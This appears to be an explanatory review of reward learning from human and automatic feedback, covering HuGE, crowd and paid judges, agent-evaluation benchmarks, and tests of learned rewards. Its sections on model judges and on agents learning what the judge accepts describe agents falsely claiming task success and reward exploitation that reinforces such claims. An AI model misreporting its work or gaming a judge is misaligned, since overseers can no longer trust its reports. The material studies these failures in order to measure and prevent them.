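The experimenter supplies a goal state g, such as a position in a maze or a picture of a finished drawing. HuGE then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a state that the agent has already visited, called a breadcrumb, with a preference for states that seem close to g.
2. The agent tries to return to the breadcrumb. It stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. From there it takes random actions, which may lead to states it has never visited.
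4. HuGE adds the journey to its data and retrains the policy.
5. From time to time, people compare pairs of visited states, and HuGE retrains its estimate of closeness on their answers.

A neural network called the goal selector estimates closeness by giving each state s a distance f(s, g) in arbitrary units. HuGE fits these distances to people's choices with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, replacing a clip's total reward with −f(s, g). (The published version omits the minus signs, but they are needed to match the accompanying text.) HuGE then picks a visited state s as the breadcrumb with probability proportional to exp(−αf(s, g)), where α controls how strongly the choice depends on the goal selector's distances. The probabilities for three visited states are as follows.

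| State | Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 67% | 99.3% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 24% | 0.7% |
| C | 3 | 33% | 9% | 0.005% |

The policy learns by hindsight relabelling. Suppose HuGE sends a robot to a door and it ends up at a window. The journey is still an example of how to get to the window. HuGE takes each state in the journey, the action the robot took there and a state it reached later, and stores them as an example of how to reach that later state. The policy learns to imitate the stored actions when given the same goal. These examples do not include the judges' opinions about which states are closer to the goal.

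### Why a wrong answer causes delay

Suppose A is the best place to explore from and C is a dead end, but the judges rank them the other way round, so the goal selector gives A a distance of 3 and C a distance of 1. With α = 1, the share of exploration that starts from A falls from 67% to 9%, and the agent needs about seven times as many rounds to explore from A the same number of times. Meanwhile, it learns to reach C, which wastes time but does little other harm. After training, the experimenter tells the policy to reach g, and the policy heads for g.

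The same goal selector would be much more dangerous as a reward. C would have the highest score of the three states, so an agent that maximised the score would exploit the reward by learning to go there and stay.

The delay can be very long, though. With α = 5, HuGE would start from A only about once in 22,000 rounds. Torne and colleagues argue that policy learning still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is wrong or missing. But the stored examples only show how to reach places the agent has been, so convergence is of little use if the agent never finds the goal.

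### Six simulated tasks with a program as the judge

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE with a program that compared states using a hand-written reward. They ran each method four times on each task. The table shows the average final distance to the goal, in units that differ between tasks. The last two columns use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One trained on a reward learned from comparisons, and the other on the hand-written reward.

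| Task | HuGE | Learned reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen (opening three doors) | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu (building a small castle) | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did better than the learned reward on every task, although the learned-reward results for the kitchen varied a lot between runs. This is good evidence that HuGE explores well, but little evidence about how well it tolerates human error, because the program made no errors. On the last four tasks, PPO also did badly with the hand-written reward, which involved no learning from answers, presumably because it explored poorly or because nobody had tuned the reward for it. In the maze, PPO with the hand-written reward did slightly better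 than HuGE, which shows that training directly on a reward can work when the reward suits the task.

Testing whether HuGE handles wrong answers better would require adding the same errors to both methods and comparing how quickly each got worse.

### Answers from 109 acquaintances

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues replaced the program with 109 people. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. The participants were untrained in the task, but they were not a random sample of the public. The researchers and their collaborators recruited acquaintances in 13 countries, who took part without pay. Nearly half were between 18 and 24, and 43 reported a graduate or professional degree.

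The instructions listed the three steps and included a video of a successful run. Participants then saw two images at a time on a phone or computer and clicked "left", "right" or "I don't know". The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. The group gave 2,678 answers, about 25 per person. At four seconds per answer, that is about three hours of work.

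*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torné Villasevil, 2023), the master's thesis that first described HuGE, reports that the experiment ran for 12 hours. One server trained the agent and accepted answers at the same time, so the agent never had to wait. In smaller experiments, HuGE paused to request 20 answers after every 50 attempts, but resumed if nobody responded within 30 seconds.

Late answers remain usable because the correct answer does not depend on what the agent has learned since. An open microwave is closer to the goal than a closed one, however long ago the agent opened it. A late answer may be less useful, though, if the agent has already moved on to the next part of the task. In a test on Four Rooms, the researchers stopped updating the goal selector partway through training. The agent still learned to reach the goal, but the earlier the updates stopped, the longer it took.

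The agent learned better from the crowd's answers than from the program's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people conveyed more information than the simple hand-written reward, which is plausible, since something similar happened on Enduro. The crowd's answers also worked better than 1,670 answers from four annotators, but the crowd gave 60% more, so this doesn't show that a more varied group of judges helps. All these kitchen runs began with five demonstrations, which taught the agent part of the task but were far from sufficient. An agent that only imitated five demonstrations ended up at a distance of 11.4, compared with 0.9 when HuGE continued the training with the program's answers.

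The paper doesn't report how often the crowd was wrong. If people did judge progress better than the hand-written reward, that reward would be a poor standard for measuring their errors.

HuGE also learned two tasks from human answers without demonstrations. Two people gave 660 answers for Four Rooms, and four people gave 2,780 for the puck task. Torné Villasevil also tried to learn a reward for Four Rooms from the same number of human answers, but that agent failed. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods using human answers, but the reward-learning method had also failed on Four Rooms with perfect answers, so human error may not be why it failed.

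### Real robots and paid judges

On a real robot arm, HuGE learned to move socks to the corners of a surface and to draw the letter U. Each task started from five demonstrations, and one annotator gave about 130 answers for the socks and 150 for the drawing. The drawing took about 6 hours of training. The paper gives both 20 and 30 hours for the socks, which works out to one answer every 9 to 14 minutes. MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* credits the 109 volunteers with training these robots, but according to the paper they judged only the simulated kitchen.

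Nobody had a formula for a well-drawn U, so two people scored the drawings from 0 to 10. The task was difficult for HuGE because wrong strokes stay on the board, so a few random movements can spoil the picture. The researchers had to limit exploration and let the agent extend its drawings slowly.

A mechanism pulled the socks back to their starting places after each attempt. Without such resets, HuGE can choose a breadcrumb that the robot cannot reach from where it is, and the robot gets trapped. Balsells, Torne and colleagues solve this in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) with GEAR, a version of HuGE that considers only breadcrumbs the policy can probably reach from its current state.

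The researchers also hired judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website that Jurčíček and colleagues had used, paying $0.50 for 12 comparisons. Four of the 12 were control questions with known answers. For a simulated Four Rooms experiment, they rejected 12 of the 78 people because they did poorly on these questions or left some blank, and kept 445 answers from the other 66. GEAR learned about as well from this group as from 29 people recruited through a university mailing list, most of them experts in computer science or robotics.

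The screening was fairly lenient. It allowed one wrong answer out of four, so someone who clicked left or right at random would pass 31% of the time. But it can still catch people who have misunderstood the question, even if they all agree with one another.

With paid judges, a wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room from 453 answers over 8 hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl from 200 answers in one hour. Both started with about ten demonstrations.

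### Noise added to a program's answers

To test how well HuGE tolerates errors, Torne and colleagues went back to Four Rooms and the program, and added random noise to the distances it compared. The noise levels went up to 1, in a task where the start is only about 1.6 units from the goal. If each distance gets its own noise, a program at the highest level gives the wrong answer 36% of the time when the two states are a whole room apart, and 47% of the time when they are 0.1 units apart.

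HuGE still learned to reach the goal at every noise level, but needed more steps as noise increased. At the highest level, the goal selector rated three separate places as close to the goal, though only one was. The agent explored all three and learned to reach each one. Torne and colleagues argue that an agent maximising this score could have settled at one of the wrong places, which seems right because the score was also high there.

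Four Rooms makes this test easy because HuGE falls back on exploring in all directions when the answers are useless, and that works reasonably well in four small rooms. A method that only explored this way ended up 0.13 units from the goal on average, far closer than the method that used the learned reward. The researchers didn't try undirected exploration on the other five tasks. In the kitchen task, where the robot has to open three doors in order, it might take so long that it would effectively fail.

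### When all the judges share a misunderstanding

Judges' random errors partly cancel out, as in a majority vote, but errors they share do not. When α = 1 and the goal selector fits the answers exactly, HuGE chooses between two states in the same proportions as the judges. If 36% of answers favour the wrong state, that state gets 36% of the exploration split between the two. If every answer favours the wrong state, the right one gets almost none.

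Torné Villasevil came closest to testing this, by training a goal selector on labels that deliberately led the agent to the room just before the goal room. The agent still learned to reach the goal, but it had a good chance of getting there by taking random steps from the wrong room. Labels that led to a distant dead end would have been a much harder test.

Judges could easily share a misunderstanding if they can't tell what closeness means in a task. In Four Rooms, the agent starts in the bottom right room and the goal is in the top right, but the only route goes through the two rooms on the left. Judges who ignored the walls would all prefer a state just below the goal room to one in the bottom left, and would keep sending the agent to explore at a wall. People can avoid this mistake if they see the floor plan. In the kitchen task, the images alone don't show which door should come first,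 so the researchers had to tell people the order.

HuGE also leaves the hardest part of reward learning to the experimenter, who must supply the goal as a state or a set of states. This is easy for a position in a maze, but harder for a goal such as "the triangle is close to the circle", which many arrangements satisfy. If the experimenter supplies the wrong state, the judges' answers may slow the agent's progress towards it, but the finished policy will still aim for it.

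## Expert verdicts used to check scripted tests and model judges

In HuGE, people's answers steered the agent's exploration during training. In many recent experiments with agents that operate websites, desktops and robots, a script or a model decides whether the agent succeeded. People play no part in training, but they label a sample of the agent's attempts so researchers can measure how often the automatic verdict is right.

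### Six experts and 1,302 attempts at web tasks

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested automatic judges this way. They gave 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks to agents built on four language models. The tasks ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in business software. Each attempt produced a trajectory, a record of the screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning.

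Six experts, all web-agent researchers, labelled the 1,302 trajectories. They saw the goal and every step, and could open the website if the screenshots left them unsure. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each trajectory: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. They settled disagreements by discussion.

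A second annotator labelled one agent's attempts on one benchmark, WebArena. The two annotators agreed on success for 89.3% of the attempts. This is fairly good, but it was measured on only about 100 trajectories, and agreement may differ on the other four benchmarks.

### Precision and recall

Lù and colleagues scored the benchmarks' own scripts and 12 model judges against the experts. A model judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and says whether the agent succeeded. They report two main figures:

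precision = correct acceptances / all acceptances

recall = correct acceptances / all real successes

Recall is 1 minus the false rejection rate. Precision is the chance that an accepted attempt is a real success.

The table compares the scripts with the most precise model judge, which used GPT-4o, on the 1,106 trajectories in the test set. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

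| Automatic verdict | Experts say success | Experts say failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts accept | 165 | 32 |
| Scripts reject | 130 | 779 |
| GPT-4o accepts | 245 | 106 |
| GPT-4o rejects | 50 | 705 |

The scripts accepted 197 attempts, of which 165 were successes, so their precision was 84%. But there were 295 successes in all, so their recall was only 56%. GPT-4o had a precision of 70% and a recall of 83%.

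This difference barely shows in accuracy. The scripts agreed with the experts on 85% of attempts and GPT-4o agreed with them on 86%, while rejecting every attempt would have scored 73%.

Whether false acceptances or false rejections matter more depends on how the verdicts are used. If a developer trains an agent to imitate accepted attempts, 30% of the training examples will be failures when GPT-4o is the judge, compared with 16% when the scripts are. False rejections can be just as harmful when the purpose is to compare agents. The scripts gave the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a higher overall success rate than the one built on GPT-4o (19.5% against 16.3%), but the experts put the GPT-4o agent well ahead (31.3% against 22.3%).

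Precision also depends on how common successes are, as in the earlier example with 100 proposed rewards. On WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, the experts counted 37 successes in 64 attempts. The GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 27 failures, or 7%, and its precision was 95%. On WorkArena++, which has harder tasks, the experts counted 52 successes in 348 attempts. The judge wrongly accepted 17 of the 296 failures, or 6%, but its precision fell to 63%, mainly because failures were far more common, though it also accepted a smaller share of the real successes. A judge that works well for a capable agent can therefore be a poor source of reward for a weak one.

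### Why scripts reject acceptable results

In one WebArena task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script rejected the answer because it had to be the park's name alone.

Programming tests can fail in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model never sees. Some tests check that the rest of the software still works. Others check the repair itself, and these come from the developers' own fix, so they may depend on details of it that the description doesn't mention.

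In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had tests or descriptions so flawed that the problems were extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

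| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The original change fixed three faults, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. That is still high, given that three engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 to remove exactly these faults. It may be hard to predict which correct solutions a test will reject before seeing any solutions.

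Such tests can also reward the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, which helped it pass. A programmer who solved the stated problem without that parameter would have failed.

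Scripts for desktop tasks also seem to wrongly reject attempts more often than they wrongly accept them. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. A manual audit of every attempt the scripts had accepted found no false acceptances. Two annotators then found 37 and 35 false rejections, with 34 in common. The main causes were ambiguous instructions and tasks with several valid solutions.

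An expert who overrules a script still has to work out why the script marked the attempt as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates correct results that the script rejects from broken tasks, such as those with instructions that are impossible to follow. Fixing the script helps in the first case. In the second, the agent may not have reached the goal, but the attempt is poor evidence of how capable it is.

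### Why model judges accept failures

The judges that Lù and colleagues tested often repeated the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another task, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge accepted the claim although no filter was active.

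Other mistakes happened because the judge missed a detail of the instructions. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased.

Judges can also be much worse at one question than at another. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the trajectories in which the experts saw a risk of side effects, but only 8% of its flags were right. It judged success far more accurately, so a judge's good agreement with experts on success is little reason to trust its other verdicts.

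GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges make fewer of these mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built on GPT-5.2 that writes its criteria before it receives the attempt. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the attempt with and without them, which helps expose false claims. Its false acceptance rate was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% for one earlier judge and at least 45% for another, although these also ran on older models.

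Rosset and colleagues define a judge's quality as its agreement with a "human oracle". One of their measures is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their acceptance rates but gave their verdicts at random. In the table from *AgentRewardBench*, κ is 0.58 for the scripts and 0.66 for GPT-4o. The new judge reached about 0.7 on its own test data, matching the agreement between people on that data.

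In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators checked a judge that also selects training data for desktop agents, without knowing its verdicts. Of 480 attempts the judge had accepted, they considered 475 complete successes and five partial ones. This is strong evidence that the judge selected clean data from those agents' attempts.

### What accuracy means when the experts disagree

If two experts agree 89.3% of the time, at least one of them must be wrong in the other cases, assuming that each task has a right answer. Suppose both have the same error rate e and err independently. They then agree with probability

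1 − 2e(1 − e)

and an agreement of 89.3% implies an error rate of about 5.7%. A perfect judge scored against one such expert would appear to be only 94.3% accurate. By the same reasoning, a judge with a measured accuracy of 86% would really be right about 90% of the time. (The experts' discussions presumably removed some errors, so the correction for *AgentRewardBench* should be smaller.)

The correction goes in the opposite direction if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes, because each shared mistake counts as agreement and makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Like the judge, the experts read the agent's reasoning, so a confident false claim could have misled both.

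Sometimes a judge and an annotator disagree and neither is mistaken. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. In their example, a user asks for a table through one booking site and gets it through another. They assume that most users would accept this unless they had insisted on the site. Other people could reasonably disagree, and in such cases a judge's accuracy partly measures whether it shares the annotators' view of what users want.

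Studies also differ in how they handle disputed cases, which affects the score. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 attempts at phone tasks. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the remaining cases until they had a final label. When the two annotators in *Agentic Reward Modeling* disagreed, the researchers kept the script's verdict, which favours the script.

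*LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, excluded disputed cases when measuring its judge's accuracy. Its two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 attempts, and the judge matched them on 202 of those, or 96.2%. Counting all six disputed cases as judge errors would lower this only to 93.5%. Excluding disputed cases matters more when they are common. If annotators split on 12% of cases, a judge that is right on 95% of the undisputed cases and half the disputed ones would have a reported accuracy of 95% but a real accuracy of about 90%.

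Human labels are expensive, so some studies use them mainly where models disagree. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* had two models from different companies label 150 attempts. People reviewed all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46, the models' shared verdict was final. Reviewing some of the agreements is important because two models can make the same mistake, which a review of only their disagreements would miss.

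### Robot videos scored from 1 to 5

Robots raise the same problem, but a robot in a real room usually has no script that can tell whether it succeeded. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text, as sources of reward. The models watched 2,831 videos of real robots and rated how far each robot had got with its task, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with scores that people had verified, using the mean absolute error:

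MAE = average of |model's score − verified score|

If the verified scores for three videos are 5, 2 and 4, and a model gives 4, 2 and 2, the error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. Progress scores are more informative than yes-or-no labels because rating a near miss as 4 instead of 5 counts as a smaller mistake than rating a complete failure as 5. The researchers chose progress scores after finding in simulation that a learned yes-or-no reward trained robots significantly more slowly.

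No model did well on every kind of task. Two models that the researchers had trained ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger commercial models. The researchers then used one of their models to train a real robot. Training with this model led to more successes than training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial robotics model, but human-provided rewards worked better than either.

The test videos may be easier to judge than those a robot produces while learning. Most of the source recordings showed successful demonstrations, so the researchers created many of the failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "pick up the spoon". A model that judges such cases correctly may still mistake an almost completed grasp of the spoon for a success.

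### ROVED asks only about uncertain comparisons

A researcher can also let the automatic judge decide most cases and send the doubtful ones to an oracle. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method that does this for comparisons between clips of a simulated robot arm. A small vision-language model first scores each image by how closely it matches a description such as "open the door". ROVED then adds up the scores in each clip and provisionally prefers the clip with the higher total.

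It then compares this choice with the prediction of the reward it is learning. If the learned reward gives the chosen clip a probability P of being the better one, the disagreement is

D = −ln P

ROVED keeps the choice if D is below a lower threshold, reverses it if D is above an upper threshold, and may ask the oracle if D is between the two. The upper threshold is about 6.9, which corresponds to a P of one in a thousand. The lower threshold changes during training, and the table uses 1 for illustration.

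| P | D | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | Keeps the choice |
| 10% | 2.3 | May ask the oracle |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | Reverses the choice without asking |

Each round adds 128 comparisons, and ROVED can request answers for at most 32 of them. It uses the answers to improve both the learned reward and the small model. The rule about uncertainty doesn't apply to the first 250 answers, because ROVED needs them before it has a reward to compare with. Like the Gaussian process in the dialogue experiments, ROVED can't detect a mistake when both of its models are confidently wrong.

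ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers than PEBBLE, a standard method that asks the oracle about every comparison. According to the project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, the largest reduction was on the drawer-opening task, where ROVED used 5,000 answers and PEBBLE used 25,000.

Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle can be a person or a vision-language model, but in their experiments it was almost certainly always a program. One set of runs used Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the main runs, the paper describes no participants. Neither does *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier account of the method, although it calls the answers "human feedback". The number of answers also makes human oracles unlikely. PEBBLE's result on the drawer alone required 25,000 answers in each of five runs, which would take a person about 139 hours in total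 at four seconds per answer. The simulator's own reward could have supplied them instantly.

The savings are therefore in the number of answers a program had to give. Choosing uncertain comparisons worked better than choosing at random, but it had no such advantage with the crowd workers' labels described earlier. The experiments do not estimate how much of the saving would remain if people gave the answers.

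### When an agent learns what the judge accepts

Human labels show how accurate a judge is on attempts like those in the sample. Training an agent on the judge's verdicts changes the attempts, so that accuracy may not hold. Singh and colleagues had the same concern when they asked people about the images their classifier scored highest.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 that are too hard for it. It completes 800 of the easy ones and falsely claims to have finished five of the hard ones. The judge accepts all 805 attempts and is right about 800, so its precision is over 99%, and an audit would probably find little wrong.

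On the hard tasks, though, the false claim is the only behaviour that earns reward, so training reinforces it. If the agent eventually completes all the easy tasks and makes the false claim on 900 of the hard ones, the judge's precision falls to 53%, even though the judge has not changed. The mistakes that Lù and colleagues found suggest how this reward exploitation could start, since an agent controls what it writes about its own work.

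It also shows why a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still be unsuitable as a judge that supplies reward. An agent can't exploit occasional random mistakes, but if the judge makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain phrase, the agent can learn to repeat that phrase.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In simulated tests on three tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos correlated strongly (0.83) with how well robots learned from it. Rahtz and colleagues had found held-out error a poor guide in their arena with apples. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped updating ROVED's small model, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. They attribute this to verdicts that became less accurate as training went on. That problem is milder than behavior that looks like deliberate deception,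 but it has the same practical effect.

*RoboJev* (2026) publicly releases a model that detects whether a robot has succeeded, but reports no experiment in which a robot learns from the model's verdicts. Even an audit as thorough as the one in *CUA-Universe* would need to be repeated on attempts by agents trained on the judge's selections. With a limited budget, the best attempts to label would probably be those the judge newly accepts on tasks the agent used to fail, because these could be either real progress or false claims of success that the judge has started to reward.

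## Testing the finished reward against the intended goal

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts can come to produce attempts that the judge gets wrong, and a learned reward has the same weakness. In most experiments the reward and the agent develop together, and researchers report how well that agent performs. A good result shows that the reward worked with that agent, but not that it would lead another agent to the intended goal.

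### Why the first agent can succeed with a faulty reward

In methods like that of Christiano and colleagues, the oracle keeps answering questions about the agent's latest behaviour, and the algorithm keeps refitting the reward. The reward therefore only has to be accurate for the agent's current behaviour.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to run. At first it falls over, and the reward is trained on the oracle's judgments that standing is better than falling. Later, nearly every clip shows a running robot, and the oracle judges which run is faster. By the end, falls make up a small share of the data, so the reward may score them inaccurately even if all the oracle's answers were correct. These errors don't affect the trained robot, because it never falls. But a new robot falls at first and needs guidance that the reward may no longer provide.

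McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent on it from scratch and scoring that agent by the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had used the same test briefly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method only produces a good first agent, it has learned a policy rather than a reward, though someone who needs just one agent for one environment can keep that agent and discard the reward.

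### New agents trained on old rewards

Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips. It usually picked the clip with the higher true reward but, like B-Pref's random-choice teacher, chose with some randomness. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

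Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. So the usual practice of judging a reward by the agent trained alongside it ranked the settings in the wrong order. The results fit McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis that the cause was the data. After 8 million steps, the clips came overwhelmingly from good runs, whereas clips from 1-million-step runs covered good and bad behaviour more evenly.

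The researchers found another kind of failure in a grid of 400 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents seldom left it, so the reward network had little data about the outer half and sometimes gave squares there very high scores. The researchers calculated the best policy for the frozen reward directly, and that policy sends the agent to any such square.

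With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. For example, suppose the best inner square is worth 10 and one network assigns 14 to an unvisited outer square. If the other four networks assign that square 3, −2, 6 and 4, the average is 5, so the agent stays inside. As with a majority vote, averaging wouldn't help if all five networks made the same mistake.

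McKinney and colleagues don't report an overall failure rate, and one would mean little because the results depended so much on the settings. In a smaller grid, for example, longer training did not noticeably harm the new agents. The experiments show that these failures happen in simple tasks, even with an oracle whose errors follow the learner's own model, but not how common the failures are with human answers.

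Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. *EvIL* (2024) reports that new agents trained on such rewards got stuck at mediocre performance in three simulated walking tasks and earned a negative score in a fourth. Averaging several reward networks and periodically restarting the agent during reward learning helped considerably.

Passing the test once may not be enough either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes rewards that trained new agents to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used to repair the reward. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps. That is sensible advice for using the reward, but a successful retraining of that length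 doesn't show that the reward would hold up under longer training.

### Rising success with a rising share of wrong objects

Two other common checks are whether the reward scores successes above failures, and whether the agent succeeds more often as it trains. *CriticHack* (2026) found, both in simulation and on a physical robot, that a reward can pass these checks while the robot increasingly acts on the wrong object.

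To see how, suppose an untrained robot makes 100 attempts to pick up a cup.

| Outcome | Learned reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the cup | 0.9 | 20 | 70 |
| Picks up the spoon | 0.6 | 5 | 25 |
| Hardly moves | 0.1 | 75 | 5 |

These invented numbers pass both checks, since picking up the cup scores highest and the success rate rises from 20% to 70%. But picking up the spoon, the wrong object, looks like progress and scores well above hardly moving, so training also makes the robot pick up the spoon five times as often.

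*CriticHack* proposes checking how the reward scores the untrained policy's failures, which predicts the problem before any training. A person could help by sorting the failures by type. Average accuracy hides the problem because only 5 of the 80 early failures involve the spoon.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training new agents is expensive, so some researchers compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a study from TU Delft, examined the measures in use in human-robot interaction. In this field a reward is usually a weighted sum of features:

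R(T, w) = w · φ(T)

Here T is a robot's path, φ(T) lists features such as its length, and w says how much each feature matters to the person. A learner has to estimate w. The two main kinds of measure compare the estimate w′ with the person's true weights w in different ways:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

relative reward = R(T′, w) / R(T*, w)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the person's true weights, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Relative reward compares behaviour: it is the reward of T′, the path the robot chooses with the estimated weights, divided by the reward of T*, the path that is best for the person, with both rewards calculated from the person's true weights. When the rewards are negative, as in the examples below, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio so that 1 is still the best value.

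In the example, a robot drives along curves to a destination, and its reward penalises long or jerky paths. The table compares two estimates in two layouts with different destinations.

| | Weight on length | Weight on jerk | Alignment | Relative reward, layout 1 | Relative reward, layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
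| Estimate B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |

(The paper prints the last value as 0.1, but the two rewards being compared are equal, so this must be a misprint.) The estimates are equally good by alignment, although A leads to a better path in layout 1 and B in layout 2. An experimenter who tested B only in layout 2 would think it was perfect.

The differences here are small, but they can be much larger. Suppose a person's weights are 1 for each minute of driving and 0.1 for each unit of risk, and the learner estimates 1 and 0. The alignment is 0.995. The robot can take a safe route of 10 minutes, with a penalty of 10 under the person's weights, or a route of 8 minutes with 320 units of risk, with a penalty of 8 + 32 = 40. Since the estimated weight on risk is 0, the robot takes the shorter route, and its relative reward is 10/40 = 0.25. If that route were even riskier, the relative reward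 would be lower but the alignment would be the same. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss has no upper limit for any alignment short of perfect, and that a good relative reward in one layout does not guarantee a good one in another.

They then checked how often this matters, using random weights in place of both people and learned estimates. The table shows average correlations.

| Planning problem | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in one layout with that in another |
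|---|---|---|
| Driving along curves | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving simulator | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Robot serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

For one simulated user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the possible reward. For others, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal, so a harmless difference can also look serious when measured by alignment. Random weights are probably worse than most learned ones, so the averages are weak evidence of how these measures behave among good estimates. But the first user's results show that a high alignment isn't safe to rely on by itself.

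Other measures compare how two rewards score or rank many pieces of behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers a ranking measure to retraining, partly because training is resource-intensive and partly because a ranking covers all the behaviour in the test set, not only the best. But this breadth can hide a serious error. If a learned reward ranks 1,000 paths correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it still orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but an agent that maximises it will choose the worst path. McKinney and colleagues found the opposite problem in their smaller grid, where a standard distance called EPIC showed the learned reward moving away from the true one although new agents performed as well as before.

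### Asking the agent to explain its reward

All these measures need the true reward. In *REVEALE*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) propose a test that in principle needs only a person. The agent explains why its reward gives a state a certain score, and the person accepts or rejects the explanation.

In their example, a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. Four rewards fit the demonstrations.

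| The reward favours stopping for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Any object | Stop | Stop | Stop |

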